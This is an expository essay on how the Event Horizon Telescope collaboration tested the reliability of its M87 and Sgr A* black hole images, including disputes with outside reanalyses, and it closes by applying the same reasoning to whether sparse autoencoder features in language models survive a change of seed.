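To compare the images, the Event Horizon Telescope Collaboration reduced each one to five measurements. Its software first finds the centre of the ring. From each trial point, it draws 360 lines outwards, one per degree, and measures the distance to the brightest spot on each line. At the centre of a perfect circle, all these distances would be equal, so the software chooses the point from which they vary least in proportion to their average. The table defines the five measurements and gives the results for 11 April. Angles run from north towards east, so 180 degrees is due south.

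| Feature | Definition | DIFMAP | eht-imaging | SMILI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diameter (microarcseconds) | Twice the average distance from the centre to the brightest spot on each line | 40.7 ± 2.6 | 41.0 ± 1.4 | 42.3 ± 1.6 |
| Width (microarcseconds) | Average thickness of the ring at half its peak brightness | 29.0 ± 3.0 | 15.5 ± 1.8 | 15.6 ± 2.2 |
| Orientation (degrees) | Direction of the brighter side | 173.3 ± 4.8 | 168.0 ± 6.9 | 167.6 ± 2.8 |
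| Asymmetry | 0 for an even ring, 1 if all the light comes from one direction | 0.23 ± 0.04 | 0.20 ± 0.02 | 0.22 ± 0.03 |
| Central brightness | Average brightness within 5 microarcseconds of the centre, divided by the average around the ring | 0.5 | 0.04 | 0.000006 |

The software assumes there is a ring and will return a diameter for almost any picture. These numbers can therefore show how consistent the ring is across the images, but evidence that the ring exists must come from elsewhere, such as the disk test.

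### The diameter

Over the four nights, the median diameter was 40 ± 3 microarcseconds with DIFMAP and 41 ± 2 with the RML programs. The four blind teams' first images, made from unfinished data, had given 41 ± 3. The other features changed more between the first images and the final ones.

Each error in the table combines two sources of doubt. One is the measurement error within a single image, which for the diameter depends on how much the distances vary around the ring. The other is the scatter in the result across the Top Set, the combinations of settings that had passed both tests. The collaboration added them as

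$$\sigma = \sqrt{\sigma_{\text{image}}^2 + \sigma_{\text{settings}}^2}$$

For the diameter, the measurement error was typically 1 to 2 microarcseconds, and the scatter from settings was at most about 1. Errors of 2 and 1 combine in quadrature to 2.2, so proving which settings were right would only have reduced the total to 2. For the other features, the choice of settings contributed about as much uncertainty as the measurement did.

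Agreement between the scripts still made the diameter look more certain than it was. Every script's image is blurred to some degree, and blurring shrinks the measured diameter, as it had with the invented crescent. For a very thin ring blurred by an amount $\alpha$, the true diameter is approximately

$$d_{\text{true}} \approx \frac{d_{\text{measured}}}{1 - \dfrac{1}{4 \ln 2}\left(\dfrac{\alpha}{d_{\text{measured}}}\right)^2}$$

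A ring with a true diameter of 44 microarcseconds measures 42 after a blur of 15. When the collaboration varied the blur on the 11 April images, the diameter changed by 3 to 4 microarcseconds, while the diameters from the three scripts differed by only about 1. The close match between 40 and 41 was also partly due to the beam the collaboration chose for DIFMAP, because with half the blur DIFMAP's median was 44 ± 5. These values are all compatible, but comparing the scripts at a single resolution would not have revealed the error from blurring.

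### The width and the dark centre

DIFMAP's rings were nearly twice as wide as the others, at about 28 microarcseconds against 16. Most of the difference comes from DIFMAP's restoring beam, which blurs the image. Blurring a ring of width $w$ by $\alpha$ widens it to roughly $\sqrt{w^2 + \alpha^2}$, so a blur of 20 microarcseconds widens a 16-microarcsecond ring to about 26. With a restoring beam half as wide, DIFMAP's widths matched those of the RML programs, as they had for the invented rings.

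So the scripts' results did not really conflict on the width. But none of the scripts measured it, since all three had made the thin invented rings too wide. The collaboration claimed only that the ring is no more than 20 microarcseconds wide.

DIFMAP's value for the central brightness on 11 April was about 80,000 times SMILI's. DIFMAP's restoring beam spreads light from the ring into the hole, and without the beam the centre of its image is practically black too. SMILI strongly favours sparse images, which pushes faint pixels towards zero. The eht-imaging script always leaves a little light in the centre because it ends with a 5-microarcsecond blur. All three values for the central brightness therefore depend heavily on the processing.

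After blurring all three images by 20 microarcseconds, the collaboration reported that the centre of each was about 0.3 times as bright as the ring, and it adopted 0.3 as an upper limit. This seems inconsistent with its own table, which lists 0.4 to 0.5 for DIFMAP at the same blur, so 0.5 would have been a safer limit. With either limit, the centre is clearly darker than the ring, but the images don't establish how much darker.

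### The bright side and the knots

All the images are brighter in the south, but the exact angle is less certain. For 5 April, the three scripts gave angles of 148, 154 and 164 degrees, and the RML programs had been off by 9 degrees on the synthetic crescent. By 11 April, all three angles had increased by between 10 and 20 degrees.

The telescopes had not sampled exactly the same stripes each night, which might have produced a false shift. To check, the collaboration remade the images using only the measurements from 6 and 11 April that had a close counterpart on the other night, about 5,000 out of 18,000, and the shift remained. Some closure phases had also changed between those nights, so the source itself had changed. But the collaboration would not say that a particular bright patch had moved, because false structure around the ring could have produced the same effect.

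Later observations showed larger changes. Akiyama and colleagues put the angle of the brightening at 166 to 175 degrees in 2017 and 200 to 218 degrees in 2018 and 2021. *Origin of the ring ellipticity in the black hole images of M87\** (2025) mentions turbulence in the gas as a possible cause. The ring's diameter stayed the same, at about 43 microarcseconds in 2018. The southern brightening was a real feature of the source in 2017, even though the source later looked different.

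*Monitoring the Morphology of M87\* in 2009-2017 with the Event Horizon Telescope* (2020) extended the record back to 2009 and also found a stable diameter. The early observations used too few telescopes to make images, so the researchers fitted a simple lopsided ring to the data. Because this method assumes a ring, it gives useful evidence about the ring's size but not about whether there was a ring.

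The collaboration did not accept the knots, even though eht-imaging and SMILI both produced them. The knots varied considerably across both programs' Top Sets. DIFMAP's smooth images could not show whether the knots were real, because its restoring beam would have hidden knots of that size.

The collaboration also fitted a plain crescent, with a gradual change in brightness and no knots. It matched the closure phases badly, with misfits between 3.2 and 11.5. Adding three blobs to the crescent improved the fit to about the level of the images, but the blobs only sometimes landed on or near the ring. A smooth crescent was therefore not enough to fit the data well, but the fits did not show where the extra light was. The collaboration concluded that it could neither confirm nor reject the knots.

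The images in eht-imaging's Top Set predict nearly the same visibilities close to where the EHT had measurements, but diverge in the gaps. At telescope separations of about 2 billion wavelengths, their predictions differ by around 50 millijanskys. The typical noise was 7 millijanskys for pairs of telescopes without ALMA and 0.7 millijanskys for pairs with it, so better receivers would not have helped much.

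### Removing telescopes and amplitudes

The collaboration also reran the scripts on the 11 April observations with the settings fixed, leaving out one site at a time. These are the results for eht-imaging.

| Site removed | Result |
|---|---|
| Hawaii | The ring remained |
| Mexico | The ring remained, but its bright side was reversed |
| Chile | The ring was poorly recovered |
| Spain | The ring was poorly recovered |

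The first result is surprising because only the Hawaiian telescopes sampled the two separations at which M87's amplitude nearly vanishes, and those dips are among the most distinctive features of the data. The failures without Chile or Spain are easier to explain. Every pair of telescopes with a long north–south separation includes Chile, and Spain provides the only long separations towards the north-east. Removing either site leaves the array with much poorer resolution in one direction. These failures show which measurements the ring depends on, but they are not evidence against it.

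The result for Mexico is more worrying. With only the other four sites, an astronomer would have seen a ring with its bright side in the wrong half. Placing the bright side correctly depended on the station with the worst calibration. When the collaboration discarded only a site's amplitudes and kept its closure quantities, the images changed less, so even a badly calibrated telescope supplied essential information.

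DIFMAP and SMILI were sensitive to the same sites. Losing a site generally damaged the RML images more than DIFMAP's, which the collaboration attributes to the RML methods' looser limits on where light may appear. DIFMAP's greater stability therefore doesn't show that it is more accurate, since its tighter limits supplied some of the information that the missing telescopes would have provided.

The ring kept its diameter and its bright side in the earlier test that used only closure quantities, so errors in calibrating individual stations cannot have produced either feature.

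Another check on calibration came from 3C 279, a much brighter quasar 19 degrees away that the EHT had observed between scans of M87. A faulty telescope should need similar corrections for both sources. On 5 April, the scripts' median correction to the Mexican telescope was a factor of about 1.5 when they imaged M87 and between 1.1 and 1.35 when they imaged 3C 279. The match is loose, but the corrections rose and fell broadly together, apart from some large jumps for M87 that the collaboration attributed to poor pointing. If self-calibration had been distorting the M87 data to produce a false ring, there would be no reason to expect similar corrections for 3C 279, which has a different shape.

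### Blurring and averaging

The collaboration combined the images from the three scripts for its final result. The DIFMAP images were already blurred by 20 microarcseconds. The collaboration blurred the eht-imaging images by 17.1 microarcseconds and the SMILI images by 18.6, the amounts that made each most similar to the DIFMAP images. It then took the plain average of the three images for each night and presented the four averages as a conservative representation of M87.

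Doboszewski and Elder call this a weakening strategy, a term from the philosopher Kent Staley. The collaboration did not know which script was best, so it gave up detail to make a claim that was less likely to be wrong, much as an experimenter might widen an error bar. The RML images may well have contained some correct fine structure, which the blurring removed along with the doubtful knots.

The resemblance between the three blurred images is weak evidence, because the collaboration chose the amounts of blur to maximise it. The agreement on diameter is stronger evidence, because that much blur would not shrink a ring from 60 microarcseconds across to 40.

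Averaging the three images reduces only the errors that they don't all share. A false spot in one image has a third of its brightness in the average, but a false spot in all three keeps its full brightness. None of the images shows the jet, so the average doesn't either.

### Priors learned from photographs and faces

Feng and colleagues, whose four M87 images appeared at the start as an example of how much a prior matters, measured which features depended on it. Their method uses the rule

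$$\log p(x \mid y) = \log p(y \mid x) + \log p(x) + \text{constant}$$

where $x$ is an image and $y$ the data. The first term on the right is higher for images that fit the closure quantities, and the second is higher for images that resemble a chosen collection of pictures. This is the same kind of balance that RML strikes, except that a neural network learns the preference from the collection. The researchers drew 128 images for each prior and night, so they could also measure how uncertain each prior left the result.

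They first tried the priors on eight invented sources. For one of these, a disk, the prior learned from photographs of everyday objects gave images with an average correlation of 0.95 with the truth. The prior learned from detailed simulations of gas around black holes gave only 0.59, because it favours a thin ring. The misfits to the closure phases were almost the same, 1.82 and 1.83, so they gave no reason to prefer the more accurate images.

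These are the results for M87 on 11 April:

| Feature | Everyday objects | Detailed gas simulations | Simplified gas model | Faces |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diameter (microarcseconds) | 42.5 ± 5.3 | 42.4 ± 2.7 | 45.0 ± 2.2 | 44.2 ± 5.2 |
| Width (microarcseconds) | 12.4 ± 3.0 | 9.3 ± 4.0 | 18.5 ± 3.1 | 13.1 ± 4.0 |
| Orientation (degrees) | 182 ± 12 | 157 ± 26 | 169 ± 15 | 162 ± 11 |
| Asymmetry | 0.25 ± 0.04 | 0.21 ± 0.11 | 0.22 ± 0.02 | 0.26 ± 0.03 |
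| Central brightness | 0.07 ± 0.03 | 0.02 ± 0.01 | 0.23 ± 0.02 | 0.08 ± 0.04 |

The diameter, orientation and asymmetry agree within their errors. The width varies by a factor of two and the central brightness by a factor of more than ten. The EHT's scripts had supported only upper limits for these same two features.

The everyday objects and the faces are the best evidence for the ring because neither collection is related to black holes. With the faces, the method apparently used an eye to account for the ring. But the researchers had faded the edges of the pictures to black, so both priors still assumed a compact object in the middle of a dark field. Feng and colleagues acknowledge that this restriction, together with the ordinary statistics of photographs, may be enough to recover a ring from these data.

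Images from the two gas priors are weaker evidence for the ring because those priors already contain one. The researchers had rescaled the detailed simulations so that their rings were between 35 and 48 microarcseconds across, which makes a result of 42 unsurprising. The gas priors' smaller errors are also misleading, because much of the apparent precision came from the prior. On 10 April, the night with the fewest scans, the everyday-object images became more uncertain, as they should with less data, but those from the gas priors did not.

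Even the diameter varied with the prior. The prior trained on faces gave 55 ± 16 microarcseconds for 10 April. The simplified gas model, which produces thick crescents, overestimated the diameter of one simulated source and gave the largest value for M87 on 11 April. It also fit the data worst, and a poor fit at least gives some warning that a prior is too rigid.

Changing the prior can also show where an artefact comes from. The everyday-object prior made some rings look slightly square, probably because photographs contain many horizontal and vertical edges. When the researchers warped the photographs before training, the corners disappeared from their test image.

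A faint patch of light to the south-west of the ring is harder to judge. It appeared with three of the four priors, most clearly on 5 and 6 April, but not with the simplified gas model. Feng and colleagues classify it as dependent on the prior. That seems right, although the simplified model allows so little light outside the ring that the patch's absence there is weak evidence against the patch being real.

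### A separate claim for each feature

The blurred average is a poor guide to what the collaboration claimed. It shows a thick ring with a grey centre, but much of the thickness and greyness comes from the blur. Judging only whether the image as a whole is reliable would mean accepting or rejecting these features together with the diameter.

The EHT's practice suggests that it is better to report reliability separately for each feature. Analysts should give the spread across methods, the error those methods made on sources with known answers, and the data the result depends on. The claims can then differ in strength. For M87 in 2017, the collaboration could give a diameter with an error, upper limits for the width and central brightness, and a rough direction for the bright side. It could only advise caution in interpreting the knots.

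## What to do when methods disagree

All twelve images of M87 contained a ring, so the EHT collaboration only had to decide which of the ring's properties to trust. Its other main target, Sagittarius A\* (Sgr A\*), the black hole at the centre of the Milky Way, was harder. Theory predicted a shadow about 50 microarcseconds across. The EHT observed Sgr A\* in the same week as M87, with an eighth station at the South Pole. Some of the resulting images had no ring, and they fitted the data about as well as the images with one.

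### A source that changes during the night

The EHT collects measurements over a whole night as the Earth turns, and combining them into one picture assumes that the source doesn't change during that time. The assumption holds for M87's black hole, which is about 1,600 times as massive as Sgr A\*, because the gas around it takes correspondingly longer to orbit. Gas close to Sgr A\* can complete an orbit in half an hour or less. *First Sagittarius A\* Event Horizon Telescope Results III* (Event Horizon Telescope Collaboration, 2022) estimates that Sgr A\* could change its appearance hundreds of times in one night.

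A second problem is that thin ionised gas between the Earth and the centre of the galaxy scatters radio waves. The scattering causes a steady blur, which astronomers can undo by dividing the visibilities by a known factor. It also adds random fine structure that no calculation can remove.

The collaboration dealt with both problems by trusting each measurement less. It enlarged the error on every visibility $V$ to

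$$\sigma^2 = \sigma_{\text{noise}}^2 + \sigma_{\text{scatter}}^2 + f^2|V|^2 + \sigma_{\text{change}}^2$$

where the second term allows for random scattering, the third for leftover calibration errors and the last for changes in the source. For telescopes 4 billion wavelengths apart, the last term was about 2 per cent of the source's total brightness. A single still picture could then fit the whole night, as a kind of average. But larger errors also let more pictures fit, including wrong ones.

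### Five teams that would not choose one image

In the second half of 2019, five teams made images of Sgr A\* without seeing one another's work. Two used RML, two used mainly CLEAN and one used a Bayesian method. They were less blind than the M87 teams, because everyone knew which data had caused trouble before. As the deadline approached, the teams told the organisers that they were not comfortable submitting a single image, so the organisers asked each team for three images or movies.

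Most of the fifteen submissions contained light separated by about 50 microarcseconds, and many showed a ring. Team 1 sent three movies. Two showed a ring, with its bright side at about 30 degrees in one and about −70 degrees in the other, and the third showed no ring. Misfits to the closure phases in the early data ranged from 2.08 to 13.80, but the images without a ring did not fit noticeably worse than the others. Total brightness ranged from 0.69 to 2.38 janskys.

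Changing the rules was a good decision. If Team 1 had been limited to its first movie, the collaboration would have counted the team in favour of the ring and never learned that the same people could also make a movie without a ring from the same data.

The blind stage therefore supported a size of about 50 microarcseconds but not a ring, since two blobs that far apart would also match that size.

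### Four pipelines and seven invented sources

For the second stage, the collaboration adapted its three M87 scripts and added a fourth pipeline, Themis, which is Bayesian. Themis draws a large sample of pictures, in which more probable pictures appear more often. Each picture is a grid of brightness values, seven by seven for the best night, with smooth interpolation between them. Along with the picture, Themis estimates the station errors, the extra noise and the field of view, which could range from 50 to 500 microarcseconds in each direction.

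The collaboration used invented sources to choose settings for the other three, as it had for M87. This time it used seven: an even ring, a crescent, a ring with a hot spot circling it every 30 minutes, two disks, a single point-like source and a pair of point-like sources. The single source and the pair resembled images that the blind teams had submitted. All seven flickered during the simulated night. Since a still picture cannot fully match a changing source, the collaboration lowered the required score by 5 per cent. It applied no separate test of fit to the real data, because every combination of settings that passed also fitted Sgr A\* with a misfit below 2.

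These are the results for 7 April, the night with the best coverage. To count as a ring, an image needed a centre at least 20 per cent darker than the brightest circle around it, and a bright arc covering at least half a circle. (The limit was 15 per cent for images without the scattering correction.)

| | DIFMAP | eht-imaging | SMILI | Themis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Combinations tried | 8,400 | 112,320 | 54,000 | – |
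| Combinations in the Top Set | 1,626 | 5,594 | 2,763 | – |
| Rings among all combinations | 91% | 84% | 60% | – |
| Rings in the Top Set or sample | 95% | 97% | 98% | 100% |
| The same, with no correction for scattering | 93% | 98% | 90% | 98% |
| Ring diameter (microarcseconds) | 49 ± 2.1 | 54 ± 2.0 | 52 ± 4.7 | 53 ± 0.7 |

The two middle rows are the most useful because they test whether poor settings were producing the rings. If so, removing those settings should have lowered the share of rings, but the share rose, from 60 to 98 per cent for SMILI. The small error on Themis's diameter is not directly comparable with the other errors, because it covers mainly statistical noise, whereas the others include the effect of changing the settings.

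The collaboration sorted the ring images into three clusters by whether the brightest part was in the south-west, the north-west or the east. A small fourth cluster held the images without a ring. These had little in common, though some showed two blobs. Images from all four clusters fitted the data, so the collaboration could not rule out any cluster from the data alone.

### How often a real ring would go missing

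The argument for M87's ring was that it appeared in every image. The collaboration couldn't make that argument for Sgr A\*, because some images had no ring. It used the invented sources to find how many images without a ring its methods would produce if Sgr A\* really were a ring. For each invented source, it chose settings using only the other sources.

| Invented source | What the table counts | DIFMAP | eht-imaging | SMILI |
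|---|---|---|---|---|
| Even ring | Images with no ring | 2% | under 1% | under 1% |
| Crescent | Images with no ring | 3% | 5% | 1% |
| Point | Images with a false ring | 7% | 11% | 3% |
| Pair | Images with a false ring | under 1% | under 1% | under 1% |

Two detailed simulations of gas around a black hole, both with rings, gave images without a ring 5 and 4 per cent of the time, compared with 3 per cent for Sgr A\*. A real ring would therefore produce a small group of failures under these conditions. A point would have given rings about 9 per cent of the time, far less often than the 97 per cent for Sgr A\*. Themis made no false rings from the point or the pair.

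Doboszewski and Elder expected their account of the M87 image to apply broadly to Sgr A\* too. It does, but the standard has changed from every method finding a feature to the methods disagreeing as often as they do in a known case.

The estimated rate of false rings may be too low, because it comes only from simple invented sources that varied less than Sgr A\*. The collaboration calls the difference slight, but in its own table the point and the pair varied by 0.8 to 0.9 per cent at 4 billion wavelengths, less than half as much as Sgr A\*. A blob that varied as much as Sgr A\* might produce more false rings, although the rate would have to rise about tenfold to explain the result. The estimate of how often a real ring is missed does not have this problem, because the gas simulations used for it varied more than Sgr A\*.

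### The night Themis did not find a ring

For the 6 April data, the results from Themis, the Bayesian method, differed from those of the other three pipelines. The other three mostly found a ring, though a less prominent one, while Themis mainly produced a broken ring or none, with a diagonal streak across the image. A majority vote would have favored the ring, but Themis had one of the better records in tests on invented sources, so its result needed an explanation.

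The collaboration looked for an explanation in the data. Visibilities between telescopes in Chile and Mexico had changed that night faster than the allowance for a changing source could account for. The collaboration reran the other three pipelines without those telescope pairs, and their rings became cleaner. It also ran Themis on both nights' data together, and every image in the sample then had a clear ring.

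This is reasonable but not conclusive. Analysts could fool themselves by removing the measurements that spoil a ring they expect, though the collaboration argues that the swings are visible in the data before anyone makes an image. The combined fit also assumes that the source behaved the same way on average on both nights, and 7 April had better coverage and may have dominated the fit. Most of the evidence for the ring comes from 7 April.

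### Which side is bright, and whether it moves

The scripts' images fell into three clusters, but the collaboration did not use the largest to decide which side of Sgr A\* is brightest. The size of a cluster, like the size of a Top Set, is not a probability, as the gas simulations show. In the first simulation, the largest cluster usually had the true bright side, but not for eht-imaging without the scattering correction. In the second, the largest cluster was wrong for both eht-imaging and SMILI.

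It also tried to follow the bright side over the 100 minutes with the best coverage. One method, StarWarps, reconstructs a movie and penalises sudden changes between frames. The other fits a simple ring to each minute of data separately. With suitable settings, both showed the bright side moving by about 140 degrees on 7 April.

That agreement depended on the settings. The movement reversed when StarWarps started from a disk instead of a ring, and disappeared when the penalty on sudden changes was stronger. In tests on three simulated movies, both methods followed the bright side fairly well in two and got the third wrong, possibly because that source had a jet and both methods assumed a bare ring. The collaboration concluded that it could not determine how the bright side moves.

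### A reanalysis of M87 with no ring

The best-known disagreement from outside the EHT collaboration concerns M87. In *The jet and resolved features of the central supermassive black hole*, Miyoshi, Kato and Makino (2022) made their own image from the EHT's public data and found no ring. Instead, they found a core of three bright features, which they took to be the beginning of a jet, and a fainter jet running outwards for several thousand microarcseconds.

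They also suggested that the EHT's ring came from a gap in the telescope's coverage combined with a narrow field of view. According to their abstract, quoted in telescoper.blog's *M87* (2022), they could produce a similar ring from simulated data of a single point, and the ring was very sensitive to the field of view. A gap in coverage leaves strong ripples in the dirty beam, the pattern that a single point makes in an uncorrected image. If the software can place light only in a small region, it has to explain all the data with light from that region, and it may turn the ripples into structure.

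The collaboration itself had warned that a badly chosen window can produce false structure. But showing that some settings turn a point into a ring does not show that the selected settings do. The selected M87 settings had reconstructed a disk as a disk, whereas a bias towards rings should have put a hole in it. The M87 tests did not include a source consisting of a single point, but the later Sgr A\* tests did, and the scripts turned it into a ring in about one image in eleven. The effect is therefore real but far too rare to explain a ring in all twelve images.

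M87 cannot be a point, because a point gives the same amplitude for every pair of telescopes and M87's amplitude nearly vanishes at two separations. Miyoshi and colleagues used a point to expose a possible bias, and did not think M87 was one.

On 14 June 2022 the collaboration answered on its website that the M87 images "are among the most vetted interferometric images ever published". *Comments on "Imaging Reanalyses of EHT Data"* (Miyoshi, Kato and Makino, 2022) quotes this statement and responds to it. The amount of vetting is a poor argument because checks that share an assumption can all miss the same error, and the disk test is a much better argument.

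### What other reanalyses can add

According to a SpaceNews piece about the 2022 dispute, other researchers outside the EHT had published several detailed reanalyses of the public data, which were said to validate the collaboration's results. How much support each reanalysis gives depends on what it changed. Rerunning the EHT's published scripts checks that the code and data produce the published images. This cannot reveal a mistaken assumption in the scripts, but writing new software with a different prior can.

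In slides on the public M87 data, Thyagarajan (2021) divides the available methods into forward modelling, which includes RML, and hybrid mapping, which includes CLEAN with self-calibration. Miyoshi and colleagues describe hybrid mapping as the standard approach in the field, but it still begins with an assumed model of the source.

The EHT's treatment of this step improved between its two targets. For Sgr A\*, the DIFMAP script tried a small blob, a range of disks and a range of rings as starting models, and kept whichever led to the best fit to the closure phases, the measurements least affected by station errors. Testing other shapes and selecting by this fit reduced the risk that including rings would favour the expected answer.

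### An elongated Sgr A\*

The same three researchers applied hybrid mapping to the 7 April data on Sgr A\* in *An Independent Hybrid Imaging of Sgr A\* from the Data in EHT 2017 Observations* (2024). Their image shows an object stretched from east to west, with a brighter eastern half. They suggest that the object is part of a disk of gas rotating at nearly 60 per cent of the speed of light. Some of their arguments against the ring are stronger than others.

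The most striking coincidence is that the strongest ripple in the dirty beam lies 49.09 microarcseconds from the central peak, while the EHT estimated the shadow's diameter at 48.7 ± 7 microarcseconds. The ripple is about half as high as the peak, with a deep trough midway between them, so an artefact from this beam might look like a ring of ripples around a dark trough. But the black hole's mass and distance, which come from the motions of nearby stars, also predict a shadow of about 50 microarcseconds. An artefact and a real shadow would both be about the observed size, so the size can't be used to tell them apart.

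A second resemblance casts more doubt, but on a smaller claim, that the three bright knots on the ring are real. They are arranged like the central peak and two of the ripples. When the collaboration simulated a perfectly even ring, the sparse coverage produced false knots, which the collaboration attributes to the ripples. The false brightness difference was less than 1.1 to 1, compared with about 1.5 to 1 in Sgr A\*, so ripples alone probably do not explain all the unevenness. But Miyoshi and colleagues' objection is still a serious one for anyone interpreting a particular knot.

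They also produced rings from simulated data that contained only noise, and from simulated data of a single point, when they used a narrow field of view and an assumed model in self-calibration. The best answer to this objection is the Themis result, because Themis's field of view could grow to 500 microarcseconds and it produced only rings from the 7 April data corrected for scattering.

The researchers' image fits the normalised amplitudes better than the EHT's ring does, with errors half as large, and they consider it more reliable for that reason. The two images fit the closure phases and closure amplitudes about equally well. Self-calibration can adjust the normalised amplitudes but not the closure quantities, so the equal fit to the closure quantities matters more than the better fit to the normalised amplitudes. The researchers also treated Sgr A\* as a fixed object, apart from correcting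 for changes in its total brightness. If its shape changed during the night, a still image that follows the data more closely may show those changes as false structure.

Two further complaints concern the EHT's procedure. The first is that the collaboration chose its image by how often a shape appeared, not by how well it fitted the data. That would be a fair criticism of someone who read 97 per cent as the probability of a ring, but the collaboration's argument was the comparison with invented sources, to which the complaint does not apply. The second is that the EHT corrected the Mexican telescope's data on the assumption that the source was 60 microarcseconds wide. Miyoshi and colleagues used the data with that correction already applied, so an error in it would also affect their image.

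They add that earlier observations at longer wavelengths had shown an elongated Sgr A\*. In one 7-millimetre result that Miyoshi and colleagues cite, the source measures 354 by 126 microarcseconds after scattering is removed. The collaboration cites the same research along with newer measurements, but describes the source as nearly round. Scattering stretches the image in the same east–west direction, so the estimated shape depends on how much of the stretching each side attributes to scattering.

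In *Black hole ring images from PSF structures* (2024), Miyoshi, Kato and Makino again argued, as they first had about M87, that the EHT's ring comes from the dirty beam, also called the point spread function (PSF). An undated poster by Miyoshi, Kato and colleagues, *A Probable Image of the Black-Hole Shadow in Sgr A\**, uses the same 2017 data but a method that produces a movie. The group points out that gas near the black hole would go round more than 20 times during a 12-hour observation. Allowing for movement seems to have mattered for them too. The title indicates that they now see a probable shadow in the data, although part of the poster is still about the dirty beam and the EHT's images.

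### Observing M87 again

More analysis of the 2017 data could not fully show whether the ring was in the sky or an artifact of the array, because every method used data with the same incomplete coverage. New observations could, because the dirty beam (the array's response to a single point of light) changes with the telescopes used and the observing times, but the size of a black hole's shadow does not.

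The collaboration observed M87 again in April 2018, and *The persistent shadow of the supermassive black hole of M 87* (Akiyama, Alberdi and colleagues, 2024) reports the results. The ring kept its diameter while its bright side turned. There is no obvious reason why an artefact of a fixed window or a favourite setting would do the same. The weakness in DIFMAP remained, because the collaboration still had to allow it an extra 10 per cent error that the RML scripts did not need.

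Miyoshi and colleagues had argued that the EHT's images wrongly left out the jet and that the ring was a result of the same narrow field. The 2021 observations addressed this objection more directly. The two new stations, paired with existing telescopes in Arizona and Spain, made the array sensitive to structure about 250 and 2,500 microarcseconds across, which earlier arrays could barely detect. JIVE's *Out in A&A*, a statement from a European radio astronomy institute, reports the first signs in EHT data of the jet near its base, where it connects to the ring. So Miyoshi and colleagues were right that the source has a jet at this wavelength, but the ring was still present when the jet was detected.

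In the blind test that accompanied the new images, Akiyama and colleagues included a large jet in their invented sources, and all seven methods still recovered the ring. Evidently, a method can leave a jet out of an image without creating a false ring in its place.

Doboszewski and Elder warn against treating such repeats as full replication. A similar group of people used mostly the same telescopes in much the same way, and an error in the shared early processing could appear every year. The later observations are strong evidence against an artefact of the 2017 coverage, but they do little to rule out a mistake that the collaboration makes every time.

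### How much a dissenting method should count

Counting methods for and against a feature gives every method the same weight, whatever its record. A better weight for a method that reports no ring is

$$\frac{P(\text{reports no ring} \mid \text{there is none})}{P(\text{reports no ring} \mid \text{there is one})}$$

Both probabilities come from tests on simulated sources. A method that never shows a ring, whatever the source, has a weight of 1, so its result doesn't change the odds that the ring is real.

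Suppose three methods report a ring and a fourth does not. In tests, each of the three reports a ring in 60 per cent of cases with one and 50 per cent of cases without one, so each report favours a ring by a factor of 1.2. If their errors are independent, the three reports together favour a ring by a factor of about 1.7. The fourth method correctly reports no ring in 95 per cent of cases without one and misses only 5 per cent of real rings, so its result counts against a ring by a factor of 19. The combined evidence is about 11 to 1 against a ring, even though three of the four methods reported one. If the three share an assumption, as eht-imaging and SMILI do, their agreement is even weaker evidence for a ring.

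For the dispute over Sgr A\*, this suggests testing both sides' methods on the same simulated data. Someone outside both groups could simulate a ring and an elongated source, each as variable as Sgr A\*, and give both groups the unlabeled data. The elliptical disk in the EHT's tests is the closest match so far to the elongated source, but it varied too little. If hybrid mapping stretched the ring from east to west, Miyoshi and colleagues' image would lose most of its value as evidence. If the EHT's pipelines put a hole in the elongated source, the ring would be in serious doubt, even though four pipelines support it.

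## Which interpretability findings survive a change of method

The EHT collaboration tested M87's ring by changing the software, the settings and the set of telescopes. Interpretability researchers can run such tests more easily, because a trained model's weights stay fixed and anyone with the model can reanalyse it. Since 2025, several groups have run them on SAEs and circuits. Some changed only the random numbers at the start of training, while others changed the data, the settings or the whole method. A finding that disappears after a small change is weaker evidence about the model than one that disappears only after a large change.

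### Two dictionaries from the same data

Training an SAE begins with random weights, which a computer generates from a number called the seed. Changing the seed does not change the model, the text or the method, so a good description of the model should not depend on the seed.

In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) trained two SAEs with 32,768 latents each on one layer of Pythia-160M, a small language model. They used the same eight billion tokens (words or pieces of words) in the same order for both SAEs and changed only the random seed. To count the latents that the SAEs shared, they first had to pair up latents across the two, because a latent for French text might be number 12 in one SAE and number 9,000 in the other.

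The pairing relies on cosine similarity, which is 1 for two directions that coincide and 0 for two at right angles. Suppose two tiny dictionaries, A and B, have three latents each, with these similarities:

| | B1 | B2 | B3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A1 | 0.95 | 0.20 | 0.10 |
| A2 | 0.30 | 0.40 | 0.75 |
| A3 | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.90 |

An algorithm searches for the one-to-one pairing with the highest total similarity. A2 is most similar to B3, but pairing those two would leave A3 with a poor match. The best pairing is A1 with B1, A2 with B2 and A3 with B3, for a total of 2.25.

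Researchers score such a pairing in different ways, so the same two dictionaries can get different scores. The average similarity here is 0.75. Two of the three pairs (67 per cent) have a similarity of at least 0.7. A more lenient rule compares each latent in A with its nearest neighbour in B, even if two latents share a neighbour, and by that rule all three (100 per cent) reach 0.7.

A similarity of 0.7 is far above chance, even though it means an angle of about 45 degrees. Pythia-160M's activations have 768 dimensions, and two random directions in a space that large typically have a similarity of about 0.04.

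Paulo and Belrose paired the latents twice, once by their encoder directions and once by their dictionary directions. They counted a latent as shared only if both pairings gave it the same partner with a similarity of at least 0.7. The two SAEs shared 42 per cent of their latents. The figure was 30 per cent for SAEs with about 131,000 latents trained on a larger model, Llama 3 8B. They also trained seven more SAEs on Pythia-160M, and about 35 per cent of the latents in a typical SAE had no match in any of the other eight.

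Some of the unmatched latents looked meaningful. One responded to abbreviated country names in citations of United States Supreme Court cases, and its description predicted its activity well. A researcher who used only the other seed would not have found this latent.

### Which latents come back

Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, trained 96 SAEs on GPT-2, each with 16,384 latents and a different seed. For each latent in one SAE, they counted how many of the other 95 SAEs contained a close match. They called a latent stable if it had a match in at least 95 per cent of the other SAEs and unstable if it had one in at most 5 per cent. About 52 per cent were stable and 10 per cent unstable.

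Descriptions of the unstable latents mostly refer to the surface of the text, such as word fragments, capital letters and punctuation, while descriptions of the stable ones more often refer to phrases, grammatical roles and groups of related meanings. Switching off unstable latents barely changed the SAE's reconstructions or the model's predictions, even though the researchers switched off four times as many of them as of stable latents to allow for their lower activity. In SAEs trained on a GPT-2 with random weights, the share of stable latents fell sharply but the descriptions could still score well, so checking whether latents recur can expose artefacts that description scores miss.

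Longer training reduces the instability but does not eliminate it. When Gerasimov and colleagues increased the training data from 10 million to 10 billion tokens, the unstable share fell and then levelled off at about 8 per cent.

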